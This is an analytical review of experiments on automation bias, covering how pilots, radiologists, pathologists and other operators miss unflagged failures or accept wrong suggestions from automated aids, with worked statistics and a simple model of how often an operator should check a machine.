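*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events. Pilots missed 36% of events outside the aircraft with a head-up display and 27% without one. The display made no significant difference for events inside the cockpit, such as a warning light.

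Among events that followed an earlier surprise, pilots missed 40% with a head-up display and 28% without. For the first surprise, when they had least reason to expect anything, they missed 37% with the display and 48% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the 2000 analysis, which found that the display impaired detection of very rare events.

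Wickens and colleagues think that a highway in the sky, an instrument-panel display that shows the route as a three-dimensional path, may be responsible. It draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit, and several of the studies without a head-up display included one, so pilots in the comparison groups may have been distracted too. The wider problem is that the pooled figures compare different pilots flying different simulators, so a ten-point gap between two groups may have little to do with the head-up display.

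Expectation made a larger difference than the head-up display did. Pilots missed half of the first surprises outside the aircraft and 23% of the later ones.

People also miss runway incursions when they have no head-up display. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but clearly visible while attention is elsewhere. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment* (Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, 2017), 60 non-pilots landed a simulated aircraft at Louisville airport. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove towards the runway and into their path. Afterwards, 42 of the 60 (70%) could not report it.

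The researchers had divided participants into three groups of 20, who controlled both the flight path and the speed, only the path, or neither.

| What the participant controlled | Missed the truck | Missed the aircraft on the second landing |
|---|---|---|
| Path and speed | 75% | 70% |
| Path only | 50% | 35% |
| Nothing; monitored the automation | 85% | 45% |

People who were only monitoring missed the truck about as often as those who were flying. After the first landing, everyone was asked whether they had seen anything on or above the runway, which was a strong hint. On the second landing, a small aircraft flew across the runway, and half the participants missed it. Those who were only monitoring improved most and reported more mental effort than before. They apparently had spare attention and began to use it, unlike the people flying by hand.

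Expectation therefore helps people who have the capacity to act on it, but nine of the 20 monitors, who had that capacity, still failed to see an aircraft cross the runway they were about to land on.

### Three experiments without a clear effect

Amelia Warden's doctoral research is the most direct recent attempt to find the effect that Yeh and colleagues reported. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) describes three experiments, one on a wide desktop display, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in a moving virtual scene. In each, people searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and sometimes an uncued target that was less expected but higher in priority also appeared.

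The cues improved search in all three experiments. People cued to the routine target tended to miss the high-priority target more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in any experiment.

These results don't contradict Yeh and colleagues outright. Each person faced only a few trials with the high-priority target, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect, and three differences in the same direction offer slight support for it. But the results do cast doubt on a gap as large as 19 points, which the race between the tank and the device may have exaggerated.

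Researchers can't easily fix the shortage of trials, because people come to expect the critical target if it appears often enough to measure the effect precisely. Yeh and colleagues accepted this drawback. Their "unexpected" device appeared twice in every 20 trials and the instructions mentioned it, so participants knew about it from the start, unlike the people who missed Kennedy's truck. Researchers could instead test many more people, with one or two critical trials each.

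### Why people miss the unmarked object

Researchers have several explanations for these misses, and most of the experiments so far are compatible with more than one.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by the mark | The mark pulls attention to itself | Marks cause misses even when people know they are meaningless |
| Stopping after a first find | People end the search once they have the marked object | The cost disappears when everyone has to search for the same length of time |
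| Inattentional blindness | People fail to notice an object in plain view | With something else marked, people's eyes rest on the object and they still can't report it |
| Low expectancy | People do not search hard for something rare | The cost disappears when the object is common |
| Clutter | Symbols hide or crowd the object | Misses occur mainly near symbols and rise with their number |

Attentional capture is probably too brief to explain much on its own. Drew's observers had the whole search to recover from it and still missed 44% of the unmarked targets. Capture also should not depend on trust in the cue, yet Yeh found less narrowing with less reliable cues. Finally, capture should have made the misplaced box worse than no box when Kunar's volunteers looked for one rare cancer, but it did not.

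Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes them less likely to find a second, an effect they call satisfaction of search. This fits Yeh's scouts well, since they could report the tank and move on, but it fits the later experiments less well. Kunar's images never contained more than one mass, so participants could not have stopped searching because they had already found one, unless they mistook the boxed tissue for a mass. Drew's observers also looked for a single T, and they did not finish any sooner with the marks.

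Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected. The term fits Kennedy's results and perhaps the missed runway incursions, but not a missed cancer. Radiologists look for cancer, as Kunar's volunteers did, and a target people are looking for is not unexpected, even if it is rare. Yeh's device is an intermediate case, because participants knew about it but spent most of their time finding other things.

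People miss more objects overall when they have little reason to expect them, which explains why Yeh's scouts overlooked more than a quarter of the devices even without a cue, while they found almost every soldier. But the device was rare whether it appeared with a tank or a soldier, so rarity alone can't explain why the miss rate differed between the two. A misplaced box can also do harm when targets are common. In Kunar's harder task, people missed 25% of the cancers outside the box even when half the images contained a mass.

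Clutter is a more plausible explanation for these misses in cockpits and helmet displays than on scans. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, describe a trade-off in which symbols laid over the scene save the operator from looking down at a hand-held display but make the view more crowded. The placement of the symbols matters as well as their number. In the 1998 experiment, people found more of the devices that appeared with soldiers when the compass scale was attached to the real horizon than when it was fixed on the glasses. Yeh and colleagues cite a similar result from Wickens and Long, who found that a head-up display no longer impaired pilots' detection of unexpected events when its symbols lined up with the world outside. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, describes that experiment, in which 32 pilots flew instrument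 approaches in a simulator. People may find it easier to attend to the symbols and the scene together when the two move together. None of this applies to Kunar's red box, which was only an outline and could not have hidden a cancer outside it.

Kunar and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call overreliance. People search less thoroughly outside the mark because they have learned that the mark is usually right. Overreliance explains Yeh's finding on reliability and the missed unmarked letters in Drew's first experiment. It does not easily explain why the extra misses disappeared in the second, unless people stop relying on marks for objects they can readily see.

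One experiment could test most of these explanations. It would use the same kinds of object with and without marks, as Yeh and colleagues could have done with their mines. Everyone would search for a fixed time and point to everything they found, which would remove both the race and the lucky guesses. Some participants would see marks they knew were random. If those marks caused as many misses as useful ones, the likely cause would be capture or clutter. If only the useful marks caused misses, the likely cause would be reliance. Eye tracking would show whether people had looked at the objects they missed.

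Researchers need the eye tracker because they can't rely on participants to report where they looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reviews evidence that people remember poorly where they have searched, and that after looking at a scene for three seconds they can't reliably say where their eyes rested. An operator whose search has narrowed may therefore believe she looked everywhere.

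## Reduced checking when the machine raises no flag

Operators also miss problems when the machine flags nothing. Few people with a smoke alarm get up at night to sniff for smoke, because they take the alarm's silence to mean there is no fire. But an alarm with a flat battery is also silent, so people who trust the silence can miss a real fire.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of the harm from reduced checking. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions at a simple flight simulator on a PC. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed either low or high for some participants and switched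 between low and high every ten minutes for others. Parasuraman and colleagues call this share reliability, though medical researchers would call it sensitivity.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. The lower need to supervise a dependable machine doesn't fully explain this difference, because one of the constant routines performed poorly throughout. People with the changing routine may have kept checking because they regularly saw it get worse.

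When people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently read the display and recognise a failure. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they apparently did not check the display often enough.

### The same events with and without an aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared one kind of automation with another. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) instead compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who had none, to find out whether people using a machine miss things they would have noticed without it.

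Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to respond before it returned to normal. The aid announced most of the 100 events and recommended the right response, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

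| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

For the six events that the machine did not flag, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even a wrong one. The 41% are therefore events that students appear not to have noticed at all.

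Over the whole session, students with the aid gave five more correct responses than students without it. The published abstract reports that students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that it handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. At those rates, the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on roughly one event in five, unless the students had noticed and started checking more.

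The students who used the aid overlooked two in five of the events it failed to announce, even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at 81% on average, so they thought it had failed to announce about three times as many as it had. Too high an opinion of the aid therefore does not explain their misses. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). But they answered after the session, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

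Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports Skitka's explanations. One is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. People clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and Skitka thinks people treat a computer as another member of the team. Another is deference to authority, which explains obeying a wrong instruction better than it explains overlooking a gauge.

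If people do loaf when they share a task with a machine, adding a human partner might make things worse, or the partner might catch events they miss. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who all had the aid and worked either alone or in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events (31%), and having a partner made no significant difference. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so they weren't entirely free to help. Still, the result is consistent with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

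For half the participants, Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. This did not reduce omission errors, which is unsurprising because the reminder did not appear when the aid gave no instruction.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The strongest recent medical evidence comes from an experiment by Taib and colleagues, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026. Readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the software missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

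Although the sample was small, all ten readers probably found fewer of these cancers the second time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a P value of 0.002 for the fall. Taib and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes between two rounds by size. With ten people, 0.002 is the lowest P value this test can produce, and it requires all ten to have changed in the same direction. This assumes the researchers compared readers, as their use of reader medians suggests.

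It is less certain that the AI caused the fall, because the AI round always came second and readers may have become stricter by then. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand, so it allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall greater strictness could explain.

On the wrongly flagged healthy cases, the false alarm rate, which is 100% minus specificity, fell from 79% to 61%. Writing z for the point on a standard normal curve that corresponds to a percentage, the shift in the decision criterion was:

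z(79%) − z(61%) = 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53

Applying the same shift to the cancers that the software had missed gives:

z(71%) − 0.53 = 0.55 − 0.53 = 0.02, or a sensitivity of about 51%

On this estimate, a general change in strictness accounts for 20 of the 32 percentage points. The other 12 would be specific to the cancers the software left unmarked.

The calculation uses medians and assumes that readers became equally strict about both sets of cases. If the wrong flags made readers more suspicious of healthy tissue, the underlying shift was larger than 0.53 and explains more of the fall. The AI may also have caused some of the shift. AuntMinnie describes a healthy mammogram with three AI marks, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them much as the absence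 of marks would have.

The eye tracking gives some reason to doubt that the second reading alone was responsible. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues as writing that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. If readers had just grown familiar with the images, they would probably have looked less at the correctly marked cases too.

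Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less and therefore left lesions undetected. The drop in fixations seems too small to carry that explanation alone. Over a reading of 25 seconds, it comes to less than one fixation. The missing one could have been the one that would have landed on the cancer, but readers may also have looked at many of these cancers and cleared them. (AuntMinnie also reports shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but in the researchers' abstract the shorter fixations are those on healthy cases with wrong flags.)

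*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish reader study, reports a similar pattern. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28%, and the average time for two radiologists to read an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13. The shorter time is consistent with reduced checking. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers also spent less time on cases with no marks (a median of 25 seconds) than on cases with four or more (34 seconds), but these were different mammograms, and those with many marks may have been harder to read.

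Neither experiment can be used to predict how many cancers radiologists would miss in a clinic, because cancers were far more common in both than in ordinary screening. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which used a similarly artificial mix of cases, warns that seeing so many cancers may make readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening. It argues that its comparisons are still valid because each reader worked under randomly assigned conditions. That argument doesn't apply to Taib and colleagues' experiment, because the order of its rounds was fixed.

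Their readers also had little experience with AI, although they had read mammograms for years. They had not seen the long run of correct results that, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, builds the habit of checking less. In routine use, readers might therefore be more likely to miss any given unmarked cancer, but the AI would leave far fewer cancers unmarked.

### The first failure after a long success

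In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, writes that experienced radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. The software could become less sensitive overnight, and radiologists would go on checking it as before.

People tend to handle the first failure of a reliable system worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Simulator studies pooled by Wickens, Hooey and colleagues show the same pattern for surprises in general, and a single surprise apparently made many pilots look harder. The changing routine in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues may have had a similar effect by exposing people to a bad spell every ten minutes.

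People may also read too much into a long run of correct results. If a machine has been right n times in a row, its operator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 50 correct results in a row, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. The operator would need about 300 in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

When a disease is rare, correctly unflagged cases are even weaker evidence that the software can detect it. At the UK's screening prevalence of under 1%, 300 mammograms contain fewer than three cancers on average, and software that never flagged anything would be right about more than 99% of mammograms. A radiologist who has seen the software correctly pass over hundreds of healthy women has therefore barely tested whether it can find a tumour.

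She also gets very uneven feedback on the software's errors. She can discover a wrong flag as soon as she looks at the marked tissue, but she discovers a missed cancer only if she finds it herself or hears about it later. Taib and colleagues used three years of follow-up to confirm that healthy cases really were healthy. A radiologist who checks less therefore finds fewer of the software's misses. The software then seems more reliable to her, and may well seem more reliable than it does to colleagues who check more, which gives her a reason to check even less.

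### Workload and the degree of automation

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the automation's reliability affected people's checking only when they had other tasks. Taib and colleagues' readers had only one task, but checking was harder for them. Someone who is only monitoring can look over a few instruments quickly, but a radiologist who wants to confirm that the software missed nothing has to search the whole image, which is the job the software was supposed to help with.

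An aid doesn't necessarily make people feel less busy. The students in Skitka's study rated the session as equally difficult, and reported the same effort, with or without the aid.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI, and made some of the estimates under time pressure. Incorrect AI advice led them to abandon a correct earlier judgement in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it drew their estimates closer to the AI's and appeared to make the resulting errors more severe. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. The AI always offered a figure, so the experiment did not test how people under time pressure respond when a machine raises no flag, and the effect may be different.

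The degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, also matters. At the low end, a machine gathers information or directs attention to it. Further up, it interprets the information, then recommends or chooses an action, then carries it out. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better when the machine worked properly and, less consistently, had a lighter workload. They also understood the situation less well and coped worse when the machine failed.

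The harm seemed most likely to appear when a design moved from helping people interpret information to selecting an action for them. An operator who chooses the action herself needs some understanding of the situation, which she can use when the machine fails. If the machine normally chooses, she can perform well for a long time without looking at the underlying data.

Skitka's aid announced each event and recommended a response, so a student could press the right button nearly every time without looking at a gauge. The software in Taib and colleagues' experiment only marked and scored places and left the recall decision to the reader, but sensitivity still fell on the cancers it missed. Leaving the decision to a person therefore does not seem to be enough to prevent such misses when the absence of a flag can convince her that nothing is there before she decides what to do.

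### When less checking is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and complacency* that researchers can't infer complacency from missed failures alone. An operator with several things to watch has to divide her time among them, and she would waste much of it by constantly checking a machine that almost never fails. Even if she checks at the best possible rate, she will miss some failures that happen between checks.

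To show that someone is complacent, researchers therefore need to know how often she should have checked. A simple model gives an answer for a machine that, once it has failed, stays failed until somebody notices. Suppose each check costs c, the machine fails r times an hour, and each hour of unnoticed failure costs k. If the operator checks every t hours, a failure lasts t/2 hours on average before she finds it. Her total cost per hour is:

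cost = c/t + rkt/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest when:

t = √(2c/(rk))

For example, suppose a check takes ten seconds, the machine fails once in 100 hours, and each hour of unnoticed failure creates an hour of extra work. The operator should then check about every 45 minutes. If each hour of unnoticed failure creates 25 hours of extra work instead, she should check every nine minutes.

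Because of the square root, checking should decline more slowly than failures do. An operator whose machine becomes 100 times more reliable should still check a tenth as often as before. The model supports Moray and Inagaki's point that reliability justifies fewer checks, but under the model an operator should never stop checking while failures remain possible and harmful.

The objection partly holds for Skitka's experiment. Her gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student had to look about every ten seconds to catch everything. Without the aid, there was an event every 40 seconds on average, so about one look in four would find something. With the aid, only six events in 67 minutes went unannounced, so about one look in 67 would find an event the aid had missed.

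The students cut back much less than that. The aid had reduced the chance that a look would find something by 94%, but they appear to have looked only about 40% less often. Someone who looks every t seconds, where t is more than ten, catches a ten-second event with a probability of 10/t, so missing 41% of events corresponds to looking about every 17 seconds. This estimate is approximate because it treats the waypoints as if they worked like the gauges.

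That makes them seem less careless than they would from the 41% alone. But looking less brought them little benefit that Skitka could measure. Their joystick tracking was no better than that of the students without the aid, so they don't seem to have put the saved attention into steering. The experiment also didn't specify how much a look or a missed event should count against a student, so nobody can calculate how often the students should have looked. Looking every 17 seconds might be far too seldom for a pilot who could lose the aircraft by missing one warning.

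In a fairer test, researchers would tell people how much they lose by making a check and by missing a failure, let them learn how often the machine fails, and record every check. Complacency would then mean checking less often than the model's recommended rate, regardless of how many failures a person caught.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants supervise a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. They recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants consulted. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed wrong diagnoses tended to have checked least. But full verification is a stricter standard than optimal checking, because it ignores the time checking takes.

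Radiologists face a similar problem, but they have to decide how thoroughly to search an image rather than how often to look at a gauge. How thoroughly they should search depends on how likely a cancer is when the software has marked nothing. Taib and colleagues' test included many cancers that the software did not mark. If their readers searched as they would with a product they had reason to trust, they searched too little for that test, though perhaps not for their normal work.

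## Accepting a wrong flag

A wrong flag gives the operator a specific place or problem to check, whereas the absence of a flag does not. People still often accept wrong flags. Some never look at the evidence, some look at it and notice nothing wrong, and others see that it contradicts the flag but trust the machine more.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots who were used to electronic displays fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, it falsely warned of an engine fire. A pilot can check such a warning against other instruments, since a real fire would normally affect several of them. Shutting down a healthy engine because of the warning alone is a commission error.

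When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who knows what an engine fire looks like may fill in the other signs as soon as she sees the warning, or only afterwards, when someone asks her to explain her decision. In both cases she can sincerely say that the other instruments confirmed the fire when they did not. Interviews after an incident are therefore weak evidence of what an operator checked.

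Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but the attempt had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

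### Looking at the evidence without using it

A computer log is a more reliable record of checking than a pilot's memory. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid identifies the cause of each fault and the participant orders a repair. The readings needed to confirm the diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to confirm, so researchers can tell from the log whether a participant had opened enough readings to know that the aid was wrong.

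Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey described earlier, and 75% did in another. Most of them had checked too little, and people who had never seen the aid fail, even in training, were more inclined to check too little. But a minority opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong and still ordered the wrong repair.

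Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that such errors can arise in three ways. People may check too little. They may notice the contradiction but discount it because they think the aid is more reliable than they are. Or they may look at the reading without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

An operator who discounts a reading has weighed the evidence, perhaps badly, and could say so if asked immediately. One who looks at the reading without taking it in may believe that she verified the diagnosis, even though she never weighed the evidence. Both opened the reading, so their click logs look the same, and getting people to open more readings would help only those who check too little.

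Some contradictory evidence reaches people without their having to look for it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which an aid advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots with no aid. If they missed this evidence, it wasn't because they failed to open a display.

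Sarter and Schroeder found more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only said where the ice was. In an experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried them out after the student confirmed. One possible reason is that all three versions began with the same diagnosis, so a student who accepted a wrong one had already made the error.

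### An arrow that points to the wrong object

In the imperfect-cue experiment by Warden and colleagues, 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets searched a room for one of 48 block models. Before each search they studied a picture of the target for five seconds. The cues were always right for 28 people and wrong on 17% of trials for the other 28, whose instructions warned them that a cue might be wrong.

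On those trials the target was not in the room. An arrow or a highlight on a small map pointed to a lookalike that differed from the target in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong | Mean time when people chose wrongly | Mean time when they correctly answered "not present" |
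|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 11.3 s | 41.0 s |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% | 37.6 s | 52.1 s |

Each person saw only two wrong arrows, so 13% is about seven correct rejections in 56 attempts. (One passage of the paper gives 57% for the picture, but 43% fits the other figures.) People did about as badly with the map as with the arrow.

To select an object, people had to look straight at it, and the headset then drew a box around it. So everyone who chose the lookalike had looked directly at it. They went wrong when comparing it with the target, which people with an arrow or a map had to do from memory.

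The drop from 89% to 13% still overstates the arrow's harm, because on wrong-cue trials the target was also absent. Establishing that a target is absent is hard even without a cue, because it means checking all 48 objects and remembering the target well enough to rule out a lookalike. The fair comparison is with unaided searches for a missing target, but Warden and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for unaided search, 65%, which combines trials with and without a target.

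They use that figure to estimate that automation bias caused about half the errors with the picture and nearly all those with the arrow. The estimate for the picture depends heavily on how often unaided people recognise a missing target. If that rate were only 40%, the picture would have done no harm, but the arrow would still have lowered it by 27 percentage points.

Another problem with the comparison is that the picture was never false. On the "wrong" trials it still showed the object that participants had studied, but that object was not in the room. Participants who chose the lookalike made their own mistake, with an accurate reference in front of them. The gap between 13% and 43% is therefore between a false arrow and an accurate picture. It suggests that keeping a reference in view helps people reject a bad match. The experiment did not test whether a false picture would mislead people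 less than a false arrow.

Rejecting the arrow took nearly 30 seconds longer than following it. People probably spent much of that time searching. At the researchers' estimate of 0.4 seconds per object, checking all 48 takes about 19 seconds, which leaves roughly ten for doubt and confirmation. People who followed wrong cues took about as long as people whose cues were always right, so most of them probably didn't notice the error.

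Even with these errors, people using the unreliable arrow were right on about 76% of all trials, compared with 65% for unaided search.

### How far expertise protects

Warden's participants were psychology students looking for objects they had never seen before. Radiologists have years of practice in telling a disease from its lookalikes, but this only partly protected them from wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described earlier. Very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, and inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate.

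Correct suggestions presumably helped, though, so part of the 37-point drop among the most experienced readers came from losing that help rather than from being harmed by bad advice.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, measured the harm from wrong flags more directly by comparing the same sites with and without one. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Ten of the scans had at least one wrong flag. Each radiologist read half the scans with AI and half without, then read them all again at least four weeks later with the halves swapped, so reading order can't easily explain the results. Readers first saw five cases in which the AI was right, and they had to look at its marks before the original images.

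| Readers (three per group) | Wrongly flagged sites rated "certainly not present" without AI | The same sites with the wrong flag | Aneurysms found without AI | Aneurysms found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

The inexperienced readers were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology. With wrong flags on the screen, they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for harmless sites instead of nine. But they also found every aneurysm, though they had missed almost a third without help. We would expect both results if the residents took nearly every flag seriously, which may not be a bad policy for beginners.

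The very experienced readers showed no shift towards the wrong flags, so expertise appears to have protected them completely. It protected the mammography experts only partly, most likely because the aneurysm flags were easier to disprove. Those flags marked normal structures that resemble an aneurysm, such as a loop in a vessel or a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. A neuroradiologist knows these lookalikes well and could rotate the images in three dimensions to see what a flagged structure was. A BI-RADS grade, by contrast, is a judgement on a scale, and an expert can inspect a whole mammogram without finding anything that proves one grade right and the next one wrong.

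The two experiments also measured responses differently. Dratsch and colleagues counted each grade as correct or incorrect, so a radiologist who moved one step towards the suggestion could be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues asked readers how certain they were that an aneurysm was there, and an expert could feel slightly less sure without changing her answer on a four-point scale. "Completely" is also based on three people and 30 ratings, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

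A radiologist may act on a flag despite believing it is wrong. Two readers in Kim's study said they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged site for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about a flag and expect the radiologist to justify disagreeing with it. A patient may then have an unnecessary scan even though the radiologist read the image correctly.

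*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a Swedish experiment in which breast radiologists graded suspicious findings on mammograms, then reassessed the images with AI six weeks later. They dropped 161 of the 416 findings to which they had given the lowest suspicious grade, but only seven of the 156 they had graded higher. Although most of these changes followed a negative result from the AI rather than a wrong flag, the pattern fits the other two experiments, in which people deferred to the machine most when their own evidence was weak.

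### Being drawn part of the way

Most of these experiments score only whether a person followed the machine. But when the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the machine's figure. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen.

Aubreville's experiment on tumour-cell percentages measured anchoring separately from automation bias. The pathology experts judged 20 images, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A simple model treats the final answer as a weighted average:

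final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

A weight w of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. When the researchers let the two weights vary independently, they found that experts put slightly more weight on their own first estimate (0.55) than on the AI's (0.44).

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A judgement qualified if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's final one were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, the 7% mentioned earlier. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to change an estimate from the wrong side to the correct one.

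The two measures overlap more than their names suggest, because giving moderate weight to the AI's estimate can reverse a decision when the expert's first estimate is near the threshold. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, her final estimate is about 29%. She has relied more on her own judgement than on the AI's, but she has crossed the threshold and counts as a case of automation bias. If her first estimate had been 10%, the same weight would have moved her to about 23%, which would not have been recorded as an error.

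The denominator of the 7% includes judgements in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the expert could not have been misled in the way the researchers defined. The rate must have been higher among the remaining judgements. But some of the 38 reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often give a different estimate when they see an image again, and the study had no second unaided round to show how often this alone would move their estimate across the threshold.

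More reversals were harmful than helpful, but the experts' estimates became more accurate overall. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A change counts as a reversal only if it moves an estimate across 25%, whereas the average error also reflects improvements that don't cross it.

The experts seemed to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates their ability. If an expert's first estimate is badly off by chance, the AI's will usually be closer to the truth, so the case counts as good advice. Her second estimate would probably have been better even without the AI, and a better estimate would also tend to be nearer the AI's. She would therefore appear to have followed the advice even if she had ignored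 it. The weight of 0.30 on poor advice is more worrying, though it too may partly reflect changes the experts would have made without the AI.

### The effort of saying no

Accepting a suggestion usually takes less work than rejecting it. Warden's participants had to search the whole room to be sure the arrow was wrong. Other systems require anyone who disagrees to give a reason, fill out a form or enter a replacement answer.

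In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the extra work of correcting a wrong figure affected 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's suggestion, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Half the workers could reject a figure by marking it as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right one. The scores come from the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

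Workers who had to supply a figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this advantage disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for differences between workers. The extra effort seems to have made them demand more evidence before calling a suggestion wrong, without changing how well they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

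The effort of correcting an AI does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Its effect depends on how often the AI is wrong and on which kind of mistake does more harm. If a missed error could kill someone and a needless correction wastes a minute, making people less willing to object would be harmful even if their overall accuracy stayed the same.

The type of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. They spent the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones, about 55 seconds, so there is little sign that errors made them hesitate.

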